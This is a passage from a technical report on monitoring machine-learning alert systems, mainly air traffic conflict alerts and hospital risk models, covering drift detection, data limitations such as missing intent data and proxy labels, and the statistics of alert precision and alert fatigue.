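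*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) analyses the same problem for a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days of discharge, so that staff can arrange early follow-up. As staff come to trust such a model more, they act on more of its predictions, and this can look like drift.

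*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng and colleagues, 2022) warns that checking a hospital's model only on patients who received no extra treatment can increase false alarms, because those patients are mostly ones the model rated low-risk, and because clinicians' trust in the model changes over time. The paper compares two better options. Analysts can adjust the ordinary records for each patient's chance of getting extra treatment, but this works only if the records contain everything that influenced the decision and if similar patients sometimes went without. The hospital can instead assign extra treatment at random, which avoids those assumptions, but no air traffic service could tell controllers to ignore conflict alerts at random.

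### Substitutes for missing outcomes

Air traffic engineers instead test conflict probes by replaying recorded traffic. Because controllers kept the aircraft apart, the recordings contain no conflicts to test a probe on. Paglione and colleagues therefore shift individual flights in time until some of them conflict, then run the probe on the altered traffic with no controller involved. A typical test has 1,500 to 3,000 flights and more than 100 conflicts. They can run the old and new versions of the software on the same traffic to check whether an update has made the predictions worse.

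Replay assumes that the artificial conflicts resemble the ones controllers prevented. The mix of conflicts matters because a head-on conflict between two cruising aircraft is easy to predict, while a marginal one between a climbing and a descending aircraft on similar headings is hard. For a test with Indianapolis traffic in *Performance Analysis of a Conflict Probe Utilizing Only State Vector Information*, Bilimoria, Paglione and Lee first simulated the flights without controllers, then shifted the recorded flights until the conflicts had angles, distances and climbs or descents similar to those in the simulation. Their results therefore depend partly on the simulation. To detect drift, engineers would also have to replay fresh recordings, because older ones don't contain recent changes in traffic.

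Simulation can reveal weaknesses before drift occurs. Lafrance and colleagues found that precision fell below their limit of 0.70 once the link between work difficulties and treatment had weakened by about a third (95% interval 21% to 44%). Staff would then know to check that relationship regularly. The result depends on the accuracy of the simulator, which assumed linear relationships and no hidden common causes.

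Experts can also review a sample of cases, for example by judging whether each of 200 alerts would have led to a conflict. If they judge that 60% would have, the margin of error is about seven points either way, assuming that the sample is random and that experts can judge what would have happened. Reviewing a sample is a poor way to find missed conflicts. If the system missed a conflict in one of every 10,000 cases without an alert, a reviewer who checked 1,000 such cases would have a 90% chance of finding none.

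Some statistical methods estimate performance from the model's own probabilities. Four alerts with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 should include 2.8 true alerts on average, an estimated precision of 70%. The expected number of misses is the sum of the probabilities for cases without an alert. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) sets out the formulas, which depend on the model still being calibrated. In two of Kopanitsa's hospital systems, calibration was the first thing to fail, so the estimated precision would have stayed high while the real precision fell.

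Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, improve on this method by calibrating common and rare classes separately. Across six tasks and 6,572 test settings, their tool reduced the error of the estimates by 43% for real-world classification. But they focused on changes in how images were taken, and the calibration still comes from old labelled data, so the result is little evidence of how the tool would perform under concept drift.

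Two other methods depend on knowing what kind of change has occurred. Reweighting gives more weight to old labelled cases that resemble the current ones, which is valid if only the mix of cases has changed. Matching pairs each current case with an old one and uses the old case's outcome, which is valid if the people are the same and only the recorded data have changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tests both on a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision with the share of events the model catches.

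| What changed | Assuming no change | Reweighting | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A data fault set activity to zero for half of them | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When both changes happened together, assuming that nothing had changed gave a better estimate than either method. Leest and colleagues propose logging data faults as they occur and reproducing them on old labelled data, but this approach covers only the faults that people log.

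### How well shift detectors work

*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) counts an alarm as a true detection if it comes within a set period after the drift begins, and as a false alarm otherwise. The detection delay is the time from the start of the drift to the first true detection. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) points out that average delays can make a detector look better than it is, because they usually leave out the drifts it missed.

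Oda ran several detectors at their default settings on simulated streams of 20,000 cases. Some streams were stable, and the others changed halfway through.

| Detector | What it monitors | Runs with a false alarm | Drifts missed | Delay in cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDM | Errors | 65% | 5% | 21–660 |
| Page-Hinkley | Errors | 13% | 5% | 90–690 |
| ADWIN | Errors | 18% | 60% of one type | 56–5,320 |
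| D3 | Inputs | 0% | All concept drift | 1,000 |
| Oda's own | Inputs and outcomes | 0% | 0% | 500–1,650 |

The faster detectors raised more false alarms. When Oda adjusted Page-Hinkley until it raised none on stable data, it missed every drift of one type. The error monitors also raised alarms when only the inputs had changed and the model was still right. Oda's own detector did best, but on a benchmark that Oda designed. The detector raised no false alarms in 40 tests, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 9%.

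Detectors generally improve with more data, which takes time to collect. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained image classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and tested them on another. Detectors that processed the photographs in batches found the shift more often as the batch size grew from 16 to 64. Detectors that checked each photograph separately could give a result immediately, but when set to catch 95% of the shifted photographs, they also flagged 83% to 88% of the normal ones.

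The results for trajectory prediction come from road traffic. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) raised the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar driving scenes from 0.57 to 0.71. This is a clear improvement, but given one familiar and one unfamiliar scene, such a detector would still rank the familiar one as less familiar 29% of the time.

### False alarms from repeated testing

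Even a sound test will produce false drift alarms if staff run it often enough. If a model has 14 independent inputs and each is tested daily at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm on a day without drift is 51% (1 − 0.95¹⁴). The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which lowers the daily chance to about 5%. The chance over 30 such days is still nearly 80%, and the stricter threshold makes real drift harder to detect.

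In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data that did not drift. The PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, on 29 days with 100, and on fewer than two with 200. Sampling noise caused these false alarms. With ten bins and a large reference set, noise alone produces an average PSI of about 9 divided by the number of cases, which is 0.18 for 50 cases, just under the usual threshold of 0.2, and 0.045 for 200. A hospital ward with a few dozen patients would have to pool several days' data before using the PSI.

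Singh also tested gradual drift, in which people's ages rose over ten days. The KS test took two days on average to detect an eventual rise of 20 years, and more than seven days for a rise of five. Singh's false alarm counts for this test are less believable. Singh reports false alarms on less than one day in 30, but 14 uncorrected tests a day should produce them on about 15 days in 30. The counts are also identical with and without the Bonferroni correction, although Singh writes that the correction reduced them substantially.

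Sequential tests allow for repeated checking. One kind works like a series of bets. The analyst starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each new case that the data have changed, at odds that are fair if they have not. Without drift, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The analyst can therefore check the stake after every case and raise an alarm if it reaches 20, without increasing the risk of a false alarm beyond 5%. If the data have changed, well-chosen bets tend to make the stake grow.

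In Oda's simulations, a test of this kind gave no false alarms. Oda says the delay is about 20% longer than with ordinary repeated testing, but in one comparison the delay on clear cases was 1.8 to 2.6 times as long. The guarantee also restarts after each alarm, so a system that runs for years needs a stricter limit at each restart. For organisations that run many monitors at once, Dolin and colleagues recommend methods that limit the expected share of alarms that are false.

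### Responding to confirmed drift

Once staff have ruled out a broken data feed, they can recalibrate the model, retrain it, restrict its use or withdraw it. Yan and colleagues advise basing the decision on clinical impact, so a shift in the inputs alone would not justify a change. For instance, they suggest acting when precision or the share of events caught falls below a limit the clinical team has set.

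Recalibration adjusts the predicted probabilities and normally keeps the ranking of cases. It needs a smaller amount of recent data than retraining and suits a change in the base rate. But it can do harm if people's actions have altered the outcomes. For example, if patients with a predicted risk of 40% get early treatment and only 15% of them deteriorate, recalibration would lower their scores to 15%. If that is below the alert threshold, similar patients would then get no early treatment, and 40% of them would deteriorate.

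Retraining on altered outcomes causes the same problem, but retraining can work very well when there is real concept drift. In one of Oda's simulations, it raised accuracy from 60% to 86%. After a harmless change in inputs, retraining used 2,000 labelled cases to raise accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6%.

*Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about letting each drift alarm start retraining automatically. The study used short synthetic streams with one sudden drift each. Detection clearly helped on some types of data. On another type, models had higher error when the detector had correctly raised an alarm than when it had not. This may be partly because larger drifts are both easier to detect and more damaging. But on the same data, even models given the exact time of the drift did only about as well as models that kept learning without a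 detector.

Automatic retraining also risks fitting the model to a faulty data feed, and it would give controllers a new model before anyone had tested it. Its advantage is speed, and the flight-delay study found that retraining worked better than training only once when drift was frequent. Developers can keep much of that speed by preparing the new model automatically and having a person decide whether to release it after a replay test.

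Restricting use makes sense when the model fails only in known conditions, as with the trajectory tool that is unreliable around storms. Supervisors can switch the model off in those conditions if they have separate error figures for them, and controllers have to know when it is off.

Yan and colleagues expect some models to reach the end of their useful life because nobody can repair the decline, or because clinical practice has made them obsolete. But a system that has drifted may still be better than none. With the invented values from the first section, if a system misses 10% of conflicts, it and the controller both miss 2.9%, while the controller alone would miss 20%. That comparison leaves out the distraction of false alerts, which could justify withdrawing a system even while it still catches most conflicts.

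## Data limitations present from the start

A drift monitor compares a system's recent performance with its performance at launch. If the system was already unreliable around thunderstorms at launch, that weakness is part of the baseline, and the monitor won't raise an alarm. Gaube and colleagues don't define data limitations, so overseers need a way to distinguish them from drift.

A fault counts as a data limitation if it would appear even if conditions stayed as they were at launch, and as drift if it appears only because something changed afterwards. Normal variation, such as winters, rush hours and storms that come once in five years, does not count as change.

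A data limitation can look like drift when it first causes errors long after launch. Suppose a trajectory predictor's training data contains no tropical storms, and its predictions fail when one arrives two years after launch. This is a data limitation because such storms were already part of the region's climate, and one in the first week would have caused the same errors. If storms later become more common, the system will also suffer from covariate shift, which will make these failures more frequent, though their severity in each storm will still depend on the original limitation.

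A model is harder to classify when an organisation moves it to a new airport, because the place of use has changed but the world has not. The test still works if each airport has its own launch date. A model that is wrong from its first day at the new airport has a data limitation there, even if it had none at the old one. The organisation therefore needs to check the data again, even if the model performed well at the old airport.

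### Missing coverage of places or groups

A model can make predictions for kinds of cases absent from its training data, but it extrapolates from other cases, usually without any warning. Testing often fails to reveal this problem because developers tend to split one collection of data into training and test sets, so both have the same gaps.

*FlowATC* (Petit, Torun and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to predict an aircraft's path over roughly the next two minutes. Its data are aircraft positions recorded within 60 nautical miles of a point on San Francisco Bay over 12 days in April 2026, cut into 1.15 million training sequences. The data are less varied than that number suggests, because the sequences overlap heavily and all come from one region in one spring. Each aircraft appears in only one of the training, validation and test sets, so near-copies of the same flight could not inflate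 the results. However, the test flights come from the same 12 days, so good results on them are little evidence of how the model would perform in January.

The model receives positions relative to San Francisco's airport, so it can learn local patterns, such as where departing aircraft usually turn, without a chart. At another airport, the same coordinates would refer to different places, and the model would probably predict San Francisco's turns there.

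A model may make errors on groups that its training data covers poorly. For example, a hospital model trained on data from adults may be wrong about children, and a trajectory model trained mostly on data from airliners may be wrong about gliders.

### Too few rare events

If one case in 10,000 is a conflict, a model that never predicts a conflict is right 99.99% of the time. Developers can give the rare cases more weight in training, but a handful of examples still offers little variety.

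Rare events also make a test less informative than it looks. Suppose a test set contains 30 real conflicts and the system detects all of them. If its true miss rate is p, and the conflicts are independent, the chance of no misses is (1 − p)³⁰. The upper 95% confidence limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%.

A system that misses almost one conflict in ten would have a one in 20 chance of detecting every conflict in this test. For larger tests, the miss rate that gives the same chance is about 3 divided by the number of conflicts.

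| Conflicts in the test, none missed | Upper limit on the true miss rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 70 | 4.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A set of recorded air traffic might realistically contain 70 operational errors, in which a controller's mistake let two aircraft come too close. *Human Factors Evaluation of Conflict Detection Tool for Terminal Area* (Verma, Tang and colleagues, 2013) describes recorded traffic with that many errors from the airspace around Dallas/Fort Worth. The errors occurred over 28 months, from January 2007 to April 2009.

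The limits in the table are also optimistic. Thirty conflicts from one stormy afternoon are not independent, so they provide less evidence than 30 from different days. And if only five of the 30 involve two climbing aircraft, the test results are consistent with a miss rate of up to 45% for that kind of conflict.

### Missing inputs

A model trained on millions of examples can still lack information it needs to predict the outcome. For example, 100 cases might have identical radar pictures. In 80 of them, a pilot already has an instruction to turn that will prevent a conflict, and in the other 20 the aircraft will conflict. A system that receives only radar data has to treat all 100 alike. It can either alert on all of them, giving 80 false alerts, or on none, missing 20 conflicts. More radar recordings would make the estimate of the 20% conflict rate more precise but would not help the system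 tell the cases apart.

Conflict Alert, the standard conflict-warning system in the United States, mainly projects each aircraft's present movement forward, and it never receives much of what controllers tell pilots. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) examined 607 conflict alerts from 22 US facilities, together with the voice recordings. In 67% of the situations where controllers responded, they did so before the alert. They gave many instructions by radio that nobody entered in the computer. The software also can't detect when a controller has arranged for a pilot to keep clear of another aircraft by sight. An estimated 81% to 87% of the conflict alerts were nuisance alerts, which are correct by the system's own rules but give the controller no useful information.

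NASA developed a prototype, T-TSAFE (Terminal Tactical Separation Assured Flight Environment), to supply some of the missing information in the airspace around airports. It follows fixed rules, as Conflict Alert does, but it also uses flight plans, standard arrival and departure routes, published altitude limits and any altitude clearances controllers type in. Engineers call these inputs intent data because they indicate what the aircraft is about to do.

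Tang's *Tactical Separation and Safety Alerting System for Terminal Airspace* compared Conflict Alert with T-TSAFE on traffic recorded around Dallas/Fort Worth on 26 July 2014. Conflict Alert gave 39 alerts for flights using the area's two main airports, and Tang classed 33 of them as false, or 85%, with a margin of error of 11 points. In 12 of the false alerts, a straight-line projection carried an aircraft across its runway's approach path when the aircraft was about to turn onto it. In 14 others, the projection took an aircraft through a published altitude limit. Intent data would have prevented all 26. Five of the other false alerts are more debatable, because Tang judged them by T-TSAFE's own thresholds and filters. If those five are not counted as false, the share falls to 72%.

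The 85% is not comparable with the 8% false-alert rate that the paper's abstract reports for T-TSAFE. The 8% comes from simulated Los Angeles traffic to which researchers had added extra conflicts, and when conflicts are more common, a larger share of alerts are true. On the Dallas recording, Tang counts three false safety alerts from T-TSAFE, or about 15%. That count excludes five alerts that would have disappeared if controllers had entered the missing clearances or route changes. Including them gives 8 of 23, or 35%. Nine of the 23 were wake turbulence warnings, which Conflict Alert doesn't give, and without them the share is 8 of 14. These numbers are too small to show how much better T-TSAFE is on the kinds of alert that both systems give.

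A cleaner comparison is between T-TSAFE with intent data and the same software without it. Tang ran both versions on one day of traffic at each of two locations, with the same thresholds, and counted the alerts for the main airports:

| Information available to T-TSAFE | Dallas/Fort Worth | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Present position and movement only | 379 | 216 |
| With routes and published altitude limits | 44 | 50 |
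| With missing clearances and route changes also entered (estimate) | 28 | 31 |

A drop in alerts is an improvement only if the lost alerts were false. Tang argues that an alert must be false if it disappears once the aircraft's intent is available. At Dallas, Conflict Alert had also given 26 of these alerts, and comparison with the aircraft's actual paths showed that all 26 were false.

Conflict Alert instead kept its total low by alerting only when aircraft were projected to come much closer. Its horizontal thresholds are 0.5 to 1.2 nautical miles, while the standard separation near airports is typically three, so its alerts tend to come after aircraft have lost the required separation. In the simulations, T-TSAFE's alerts came an average of 45 seconds before the loss. Controllers advising NASA considered 40 seconds enough, but about 20% of the warnings were shorter than ten seconds. Verma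 and colleagues also summarise an earlier test that compared T-TSAFE with a software model of Conflict Alert. False alerts fell from 20 an hour to two when altitude intent was available, with an average warning of 38 seconds.

The benefit depends on having intent data, which the small airports around Los Angeles lacked. There, T-TSAFE without intent data reproduced 53 of Conflict Alert's warnings about pairs of tracked flights, and the full version still gave 52 of them.

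Controllers could type in the missing clearances, and in NASA's simulations an alert disappeared as soon as they entered the new altitude. Allendoerfer and colleagues think this is the wrong solution because controllers in heavy traffic concentrate on separating aircraft and talking to pilots, so they would stop making entries when the alerts matter most. Tang, however, expects little extra work, since controllers would enter only altitudes that the published limits don't explain. Collecting the information automatically would avoid the dispute. Allendoerfer and colleagues suggest reading it from digital messages to pilots, and Petit and colleagues plan to add radio transcripts, weather and flight plans to their model.

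The San Francisco model currently receives neither runway assignments nor controllers' instructions. If an aircraft could either turn left or fly straight, a model trained to make one prediction with the smallest average squared error will tend to predict a path midway between the two, which no pilot would fly. Petit and colleagues instead generate many possible paths. In their medium-sized version, a single generated path was off by 996 metres on average, while the closest of 20 was off by 306. Nobody knows in advance which of the 20 is closest, so the paths show the controller how uncertain the prediction is, but not which way the aircraft will turn.

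Medical systems have similar gaps. Gaube and colleagues note that logs from automated insulin delivery systems may not record exercise or illness, both of which affect how much insulin a patient needs.

### Wrong or proxy labels

A label is the recorded outcome that developers train a model to predict. When nobody recorded the outcome developers care about, they may use a proxy label, a related outcome that is easier to obtain. A sepsis model, for instance, might use the time doctors ordered antibiotics instead of the time the illness began. It would then predict when doctors order antibiotics, including any delay in ordering them.

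For conflict alerts, the obvious proxy is whether two aircraft lost separation, but controllers prevent most such losses, which distorts training as well as monitoring. Suppose every conflict would end in a loss of separation if no controller acted, and controllers resolve 99% of head-on conflicts, which are easy to see, but only 80% of conflicts between a climbing and a descending aircraft. A model trained on losses of separation would learn a risk of 1% for head-on conflicts and 20% for the others. It might then give no alert for two aircraft flying straight at each other.

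Better labels take more work. In the simulations, Tang had a record of what controllers and pilots did. Tang counted an alert with no loss of separation as valid if a controller or pilot had averted the loss by acting between 20 seconds before the first detection and ten seconds after the last. The real traffic recordings had no such record, so Tang had to judge from the flight paths. Even with a record, some cases are borderline. Tang classed one alert as false after the simulated aircraft began its descent 20 seconds later than predicted, just long enough for it to settle on its approach, where the separation rule no longer applied.

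Controllers' responses are also an imperfect proxy for whether an alert was useful. Allendoerfer and colleagues found no response to 62% of conflict alerts for aircraft flying between airports and 44% of those for aircraft near airports. None of these cases ended in an operational error, but the recordings can't show whether the controller dismissed the alert or failed to notice it. A developer who labelled every unanswered alert as useless could train the system to withhold the kind of alerts that busy controllers had overlooked.

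### Poor or late sensor data

Many newer trajectory models use ADS-B, a system in which each aircraft broadcasts its own position. Aircraft get that position mainly from satellite navigation, whose signals can be jammed (drowned out) or spoofed (faked). A spoofed aircraft can broadcast a position miles from where it is. A model that relies on ADS-B alone will forecast from that false position, although a comparison with radar might reveal the error.

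According to *Strengthening aviation resilience against GNSS interference*, from CANSO, the trade association of air traffic services, interference has risen since late 2023 from hundreds to thousands of events a day worldwide. EUROCONTROL expects it to continue for the foreseeable future. Under the launch-day test, the increase was a change in the data feed for a system that went live in 2022, but bad positions are a limitation from the start for one that goes live near a conflict zone today.

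Interference can also make aircraft behave in ways that no model would forecast. CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference Jamming and Spoofing* (2026) describes an aircraft that received a ground-proximity warning at 1,800 feet in April 2024, after being cleared to land. The crew climbed to 6,500 feet without first telling the controller, although the published procedure for an abandoned landing stopped at 2,000. By luck, no other aircraft was above them. The controllers' federation IFATCA (2025) explains that newer terrain-warning systems rely on satellite position and can give false warnings long after the spoofing, even at cruising altitude. Controllers may therefore have to deal with the effects in airspace with no interference.

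Correct data can still arrive too late. If an aircraft is flying at 450 knots, a position that is 12 seconds old is wrong by 1.5 nautical miles, which is 30% of a five-mile separation limit. Infrequent data also makes predictions less accurate. Petit and colleagues normally had a position about every three seconds. When they retrained their model with a position about every five seconds, the error of the best of 20 predicted paths rose by 5%. With a position about every 20 seconds, it rose by 44%.

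Designers can filter out random noise by waiting for confirmation. T-TSAFE gives an alert only if it predicts the conflict in a set number of recent radar updates, for example three of the last five. This removes alerts caused by one bad reading but reduces the warning time. It doesn't help against spoofing, which can produce a series of consistent but wrong positions.

### What more data can cure

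More data can fill gaps in coverage if it comes from the missing places and groups. When Petit and colleagues enlarged their model from 7.1 to 20.7 million parameters, the error of the best of its 20 predicted paths stayed at about 306 metres. They take this as a sign that the model had learned nearly all it could from 12 days of traffic, though they trained each version only once, and a model of another type was still improving at the larger size. If they are right, more days of traffic around San Francisco would probably improve predictions there, but using the model in Denver would require data from Denver.

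Collecting more data can in principle fix a shortage of rare events, but slowly. At the rate of the Dallas recordings, 70 errors in 28 months, collecting 300 would take ten years. Developers can also pool data from many airports or add artificial conflicts like those in replay tests, but the pooled or artificial conflicts may differ from those that occur when the system is in use.

More data of the same kind does not fix missing inputs or wrong labels. If a model lacks controllers' clearances, they have to be added to its inputs. When labels are wrong, a larger dataset is more misleading because it narrows the confidence interval around the wrong answer. The remedy is to relabel the cases or find a better outcome to predict. Bad sensor data requires a repair or an independent source.

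Until such a fix is available, the organisation should permit the system only where its data are adequate. It might approve a trajectory model for one airport and season, or switch off forecasts based on ADS-B alone in regions with frequent spoofing. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, publishes a ranking of affected regions, which Ankara topped on 25 November 2026. The air traffic control process that Gaube and colleagues outline already lets staff disable particular AI functions in some situations and return to manual procedures.

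Staff always know which airport they are working at, but may not know that someone is spoofing an aircraft. With conflict alerts, the missing clearance can affect any flight at any time, so the organisation cannot avoid the problem by restricting where or when it uses the alerts. It can instead limit the actions that follow an alert. If 85% of alerts are false, an alert is still a reason for a controller to look at two aircraft, but a poor basis for automatically turning one of them.

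## What alert fatigue is and why most alerts for rare events are false

Operators with alert fatigue may respond to alerts late, only glance at them, or not respond at all, because they have received too many alerts or alerts that weren't useful. The cry-wolf effect is the part of this decline in response that false alerts cause.

### Problems that look like alert fatigue

A missed alert does not prove alert fatigue. Other conditions can have the same result, and they need different remedies.

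| Condition | Test case | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Alert fatigue | A rested controller with light traffic answers every pilot promptly but dismisses a true alert unread, because the last 30 told her nothing | Only her response to alerts has declined |
| Tiredness | Near the end of a night shift, she is slow to answer alerts, pilots and the telephone | All her work suffers, and sleep restores it |
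| Overload at one moment | She overlooks an alert while handling an emergency, but answers the next one at once | Other work took her attention |
| Declining vigilance | After three quiet hours without an alert, she is slow to notice the first | Too little had happened to keep her attentive |
| Automation complacency | The system misses a conflict, and so does she, because she had stopped checking for herself | The system had usually been right |

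*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) treats alert fatigue and complacency as opposite failures. Operators with alert fatigue stop paying attention to a display that keeps raising false alarms, while complacent operators stop questioning one that has proved reliable.

The conditions can also occur together. For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. Some reported more alert fatigue late at night and at the end of a shift.

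### Competing definitions

Researchers don't agree on a definition of alert fatigue. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, a review that tried to harmonise existing definitions, found that many publications described the phenomenon only loosely.

One of the few formal definitions comes from computer security. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, surveyed research on the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks. In their definition, alert fatigue emerges when at least one of three quantities exceeds a tolerance that the site has set:

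- the share of alerts on which analysts make no decision
- the share of harmless alerts that analysts wrongly label as malicious
- the fall in analysts' accuracy since the start of the shift

Measuring these quantities does not establish what caused them. An understaffed centre could exceed the first tolerance on its opening day, before alerts had fatigued anyone, and ordinary tiredness could cause the fall in accuracy.

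The definition can also miss the worst cases. Suppose an analyst marks every alert as harmless without reading it. The first two quantities are zero, because she has decided on every alert and labelled none as malicious. Ndichu and colleagues cite a large centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. Her accuracy there would be about 99.99%, so she would pass all three tests.

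Newton and colleagues instead define alert fatigue as a mental state that people experience to varying degrees. The doctors described three forms of it: not noticing an alert, recognising an alert and dismissing it by habit, and finding an alert too much effort to interpret. A quick dismissal might indicate fatigue or an expert recognising a useless alert, so Newton and colleagues argue that override rates and response times are not enough to measure fatigue, and recommend asking clinicians as well.

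Their objection is good, but safety depends on what people do. A doctor who finds alerts exhausting but still reads each one has not yet become less safe in this respect. A better behavioural measure is the response to true alerts alone, since quickly dismissing a false alert does no harm. However, true alerts may be scarce, which would make this measure hard to use.

### Alert precision

Suppose a conflict alert system examines 10,000 pairs of aircraft a day, 20 of which are in conflict. It gives an alert for 95% of the conflicts (its hit rate) and 0.5% of the safe pairs (its false alert rate).

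| | Conflict | No conflict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 19 | 50 | 69 |
| No alert | 1 | 9,930 | 9,931 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

The system is right about 99.5% of all pairs, yet only 19 of its 69 alerts are true. Its alert precision, the share of alerts that are true, is therefore about 28%. In general, with base rate b, hit rate h and false alert rate f,

precision = bh ÷ (bh + (1 − b)f).

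The share of alerts that are true equals the share of pairs that produce a true alert divided by the share that produce any alert. In this example, it is 0.0019 ÷ (0.0019 + 0.00499), or 28%.

A conflict is 190 times as likely as a safe pair to set off an alert (95% ÷ 0.5%), but most alerts are still false because safe pairs outnumber conflicts by 499 to 1. To reach 50% precision, the system would have to cut its false alert rate from 0.5% to 0.19%. To reach 90%, it would have to cut the rate to about 0.02%, or about two false alerts a day.

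The same system's precision would be higher where conflicts were more common. It would be 79% with 200 conflicts among the 10,000 pairs, and 4% with only two. In an experiment reported in *Is Operators’ Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?* (2010), Wiczorek and Manzey kept an alarm's hit rate at 80% and its false alarm rate at 40%, and varied only the base rate, from 5% to 80%. The precision ranged from about 10% to 90%.

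Published figures need careful reading because studies define their terms differently. Some use "false alert rate" for the share of alerts that are false, which would be 72% in this example, not 0.5%. EUROCONTROL's (2017) guidelines for Short Term Conflict Alert, the European name for such systems, use "false alert" only for cases such as radar reflections. An alert for an aircraft that was about to turn away anyway could be a nuisance alert under these guidelines but a false alert in the table above.

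A true alert can also be a nuisance if the controller already knows about the conflict. In the first section's example, the controller overlooked 20% of conflicts when no alert sounded. At that rate, about four of the 19 true alerts would be for conflicts she didn't already know about. That makes one alert in 18 useful, a much lower share than the precision.

### Moving the threshold

The table shows the trade-off between misses and false alerts at four settings of the invented system. A stricter setting requires stronger evidence before the system gives an alert. The figures are based on the assumptions that the system gives each pair a danger score, and that the scores of conflicts and of safe pairs follow bell curves of equal width.

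| Setting | Conflicts missed per day | False alerts per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very sensitive | 0.2 | 290 | 6% |
| Original | 1 | 50 | 28% |
| Stricter | 2 | 16 | 52% |
| Very strict | 4 | 4 | 82% |

Each further conflict caught brings more false alerts than the last. Moving from "stricter" to "original" catches one more conflict a day and adds about 34 false alerts, while moving from "original" to "very sensitive" catches 0.8 more and adds 240.

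Designers usually choose a sensitive setting because they consider a miss worse than a false alert, as Wickens and Colcombe note in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007). But alert fatigue can offset the benefit. By the first section's formula, if a system misses 5% of conflicts and the controller fails to answer 1% of true alerts, just under 2% of conflicts get past both. The very sensitive setting misses only 1% of conflicts but gives more than four times as many alerts. If the extra alerts raise the share of true alerts the controller fails to answer from 1% to more than 1.8%, more conflicts get past both than with the less sensitive setting.

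The trade-off also appears in real traffic. In *Assessment & optimisation of STCA performance* (2008), Reckhouse, Everson and colleagues studied the conflict alert system at the Manchester control centre, using about 50,000 pairs of aircraft tracks from June 2007. Staff, partly using software, had marked which pairs deserved an alert. Such systems typically have over 1,000 adjustable parameters, so the researchers automated the search for good settings. Their program repeatedly changed the parameters at random, ran the alert system on the recorded pairs, and kept a setting only if no other was better on both hits and false alerts.

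The most sensitive of the best settings caught 93.5% of the pairs that deserved an alert, but also gave alerts for 14.3% of those that didn't. The setting that the centre's staff had tuned by hand was close to the bend in the curve, so a stricter one would have lost many genuine alerts and removed few false ones, while a more sensitive one would have added many false alerts and few genuine ones. Some settings found in the search were slightly better than the centre's on both measures. Once staff are using one of the best settings, they can improve one measure only by worsening the other, unless they improve the system itself, for example by supplying the intent data that T-TSAFE uses.

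A system that warns earlier also gives more false alerts or misses more conflicts, because an aircraft's position is harder to predict further ahead. EUROCONTROL accepts that an air traffic service may limit the warning time to reduce nuisance alerts. It also cautions that the system should not be expected to give adequate warning of every relevant conflict.

### Compliance and reliance

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes two ways of depending on an alert system. Compliance means acting when the system gives an alert, and reliance means not taking precautions when it is silent. Alert fatigue is a loss of compliance, while automation complacency is often too much reliance.

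In principle, a controller's trust in an alert should depend only on the alert's precision, and trust in silence should depend on the chance that a silent system has missed something. In the 10,000-pair example, an alert is right 28% of the time and silence is right 99.99% of the time, so a controller could reasonably be suspicious of the alerts and still trust the silence. A more sensitive setting should widen this gap, since it makes alerts less precise and silence more reliable.

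False alarms can reduce people's reliance on a system's silence as well as their compliance with its alerts. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) cites experiments that found both effects, and its own experiment also found less reliance when alerts were less precise. A controller tired of false alerts might therefore go back to checking the traffic herself, which would protect her against the system's misses but take up much of the attention the system was meant to save.

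To measure compliance, researchers need to know what people would have done without the alert. A controller who turns an aircraft just after an alert may have been about to do so anyway. Wiczorek and colleagues had students search blurred images for a target, with and without a warning light. They measured how readily people reported a target by

c = −½ × (z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)),

where the rates are the person's own and z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A lower c means that the person needs less evidence. Suppose someone working without the light reports 69% of the targets and wrongly reports one in 31% of the empty images. Her c is 0. If the light comes on and the figures rise to 93% and 69%, her c is about −1. Compliance is the difference, in this case 1, and a value of 0 would mean that the light had made no difference to her.

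### Three possible mechanisms

An IFATCA working paper (2025) says that controllers who get too many nuisance alerts may start to ignore them, become desensitised and trust the system less. These may be separate processes, and an organisation that addresses the wrong one could spend money on new alert sounds when it needed better alerts.

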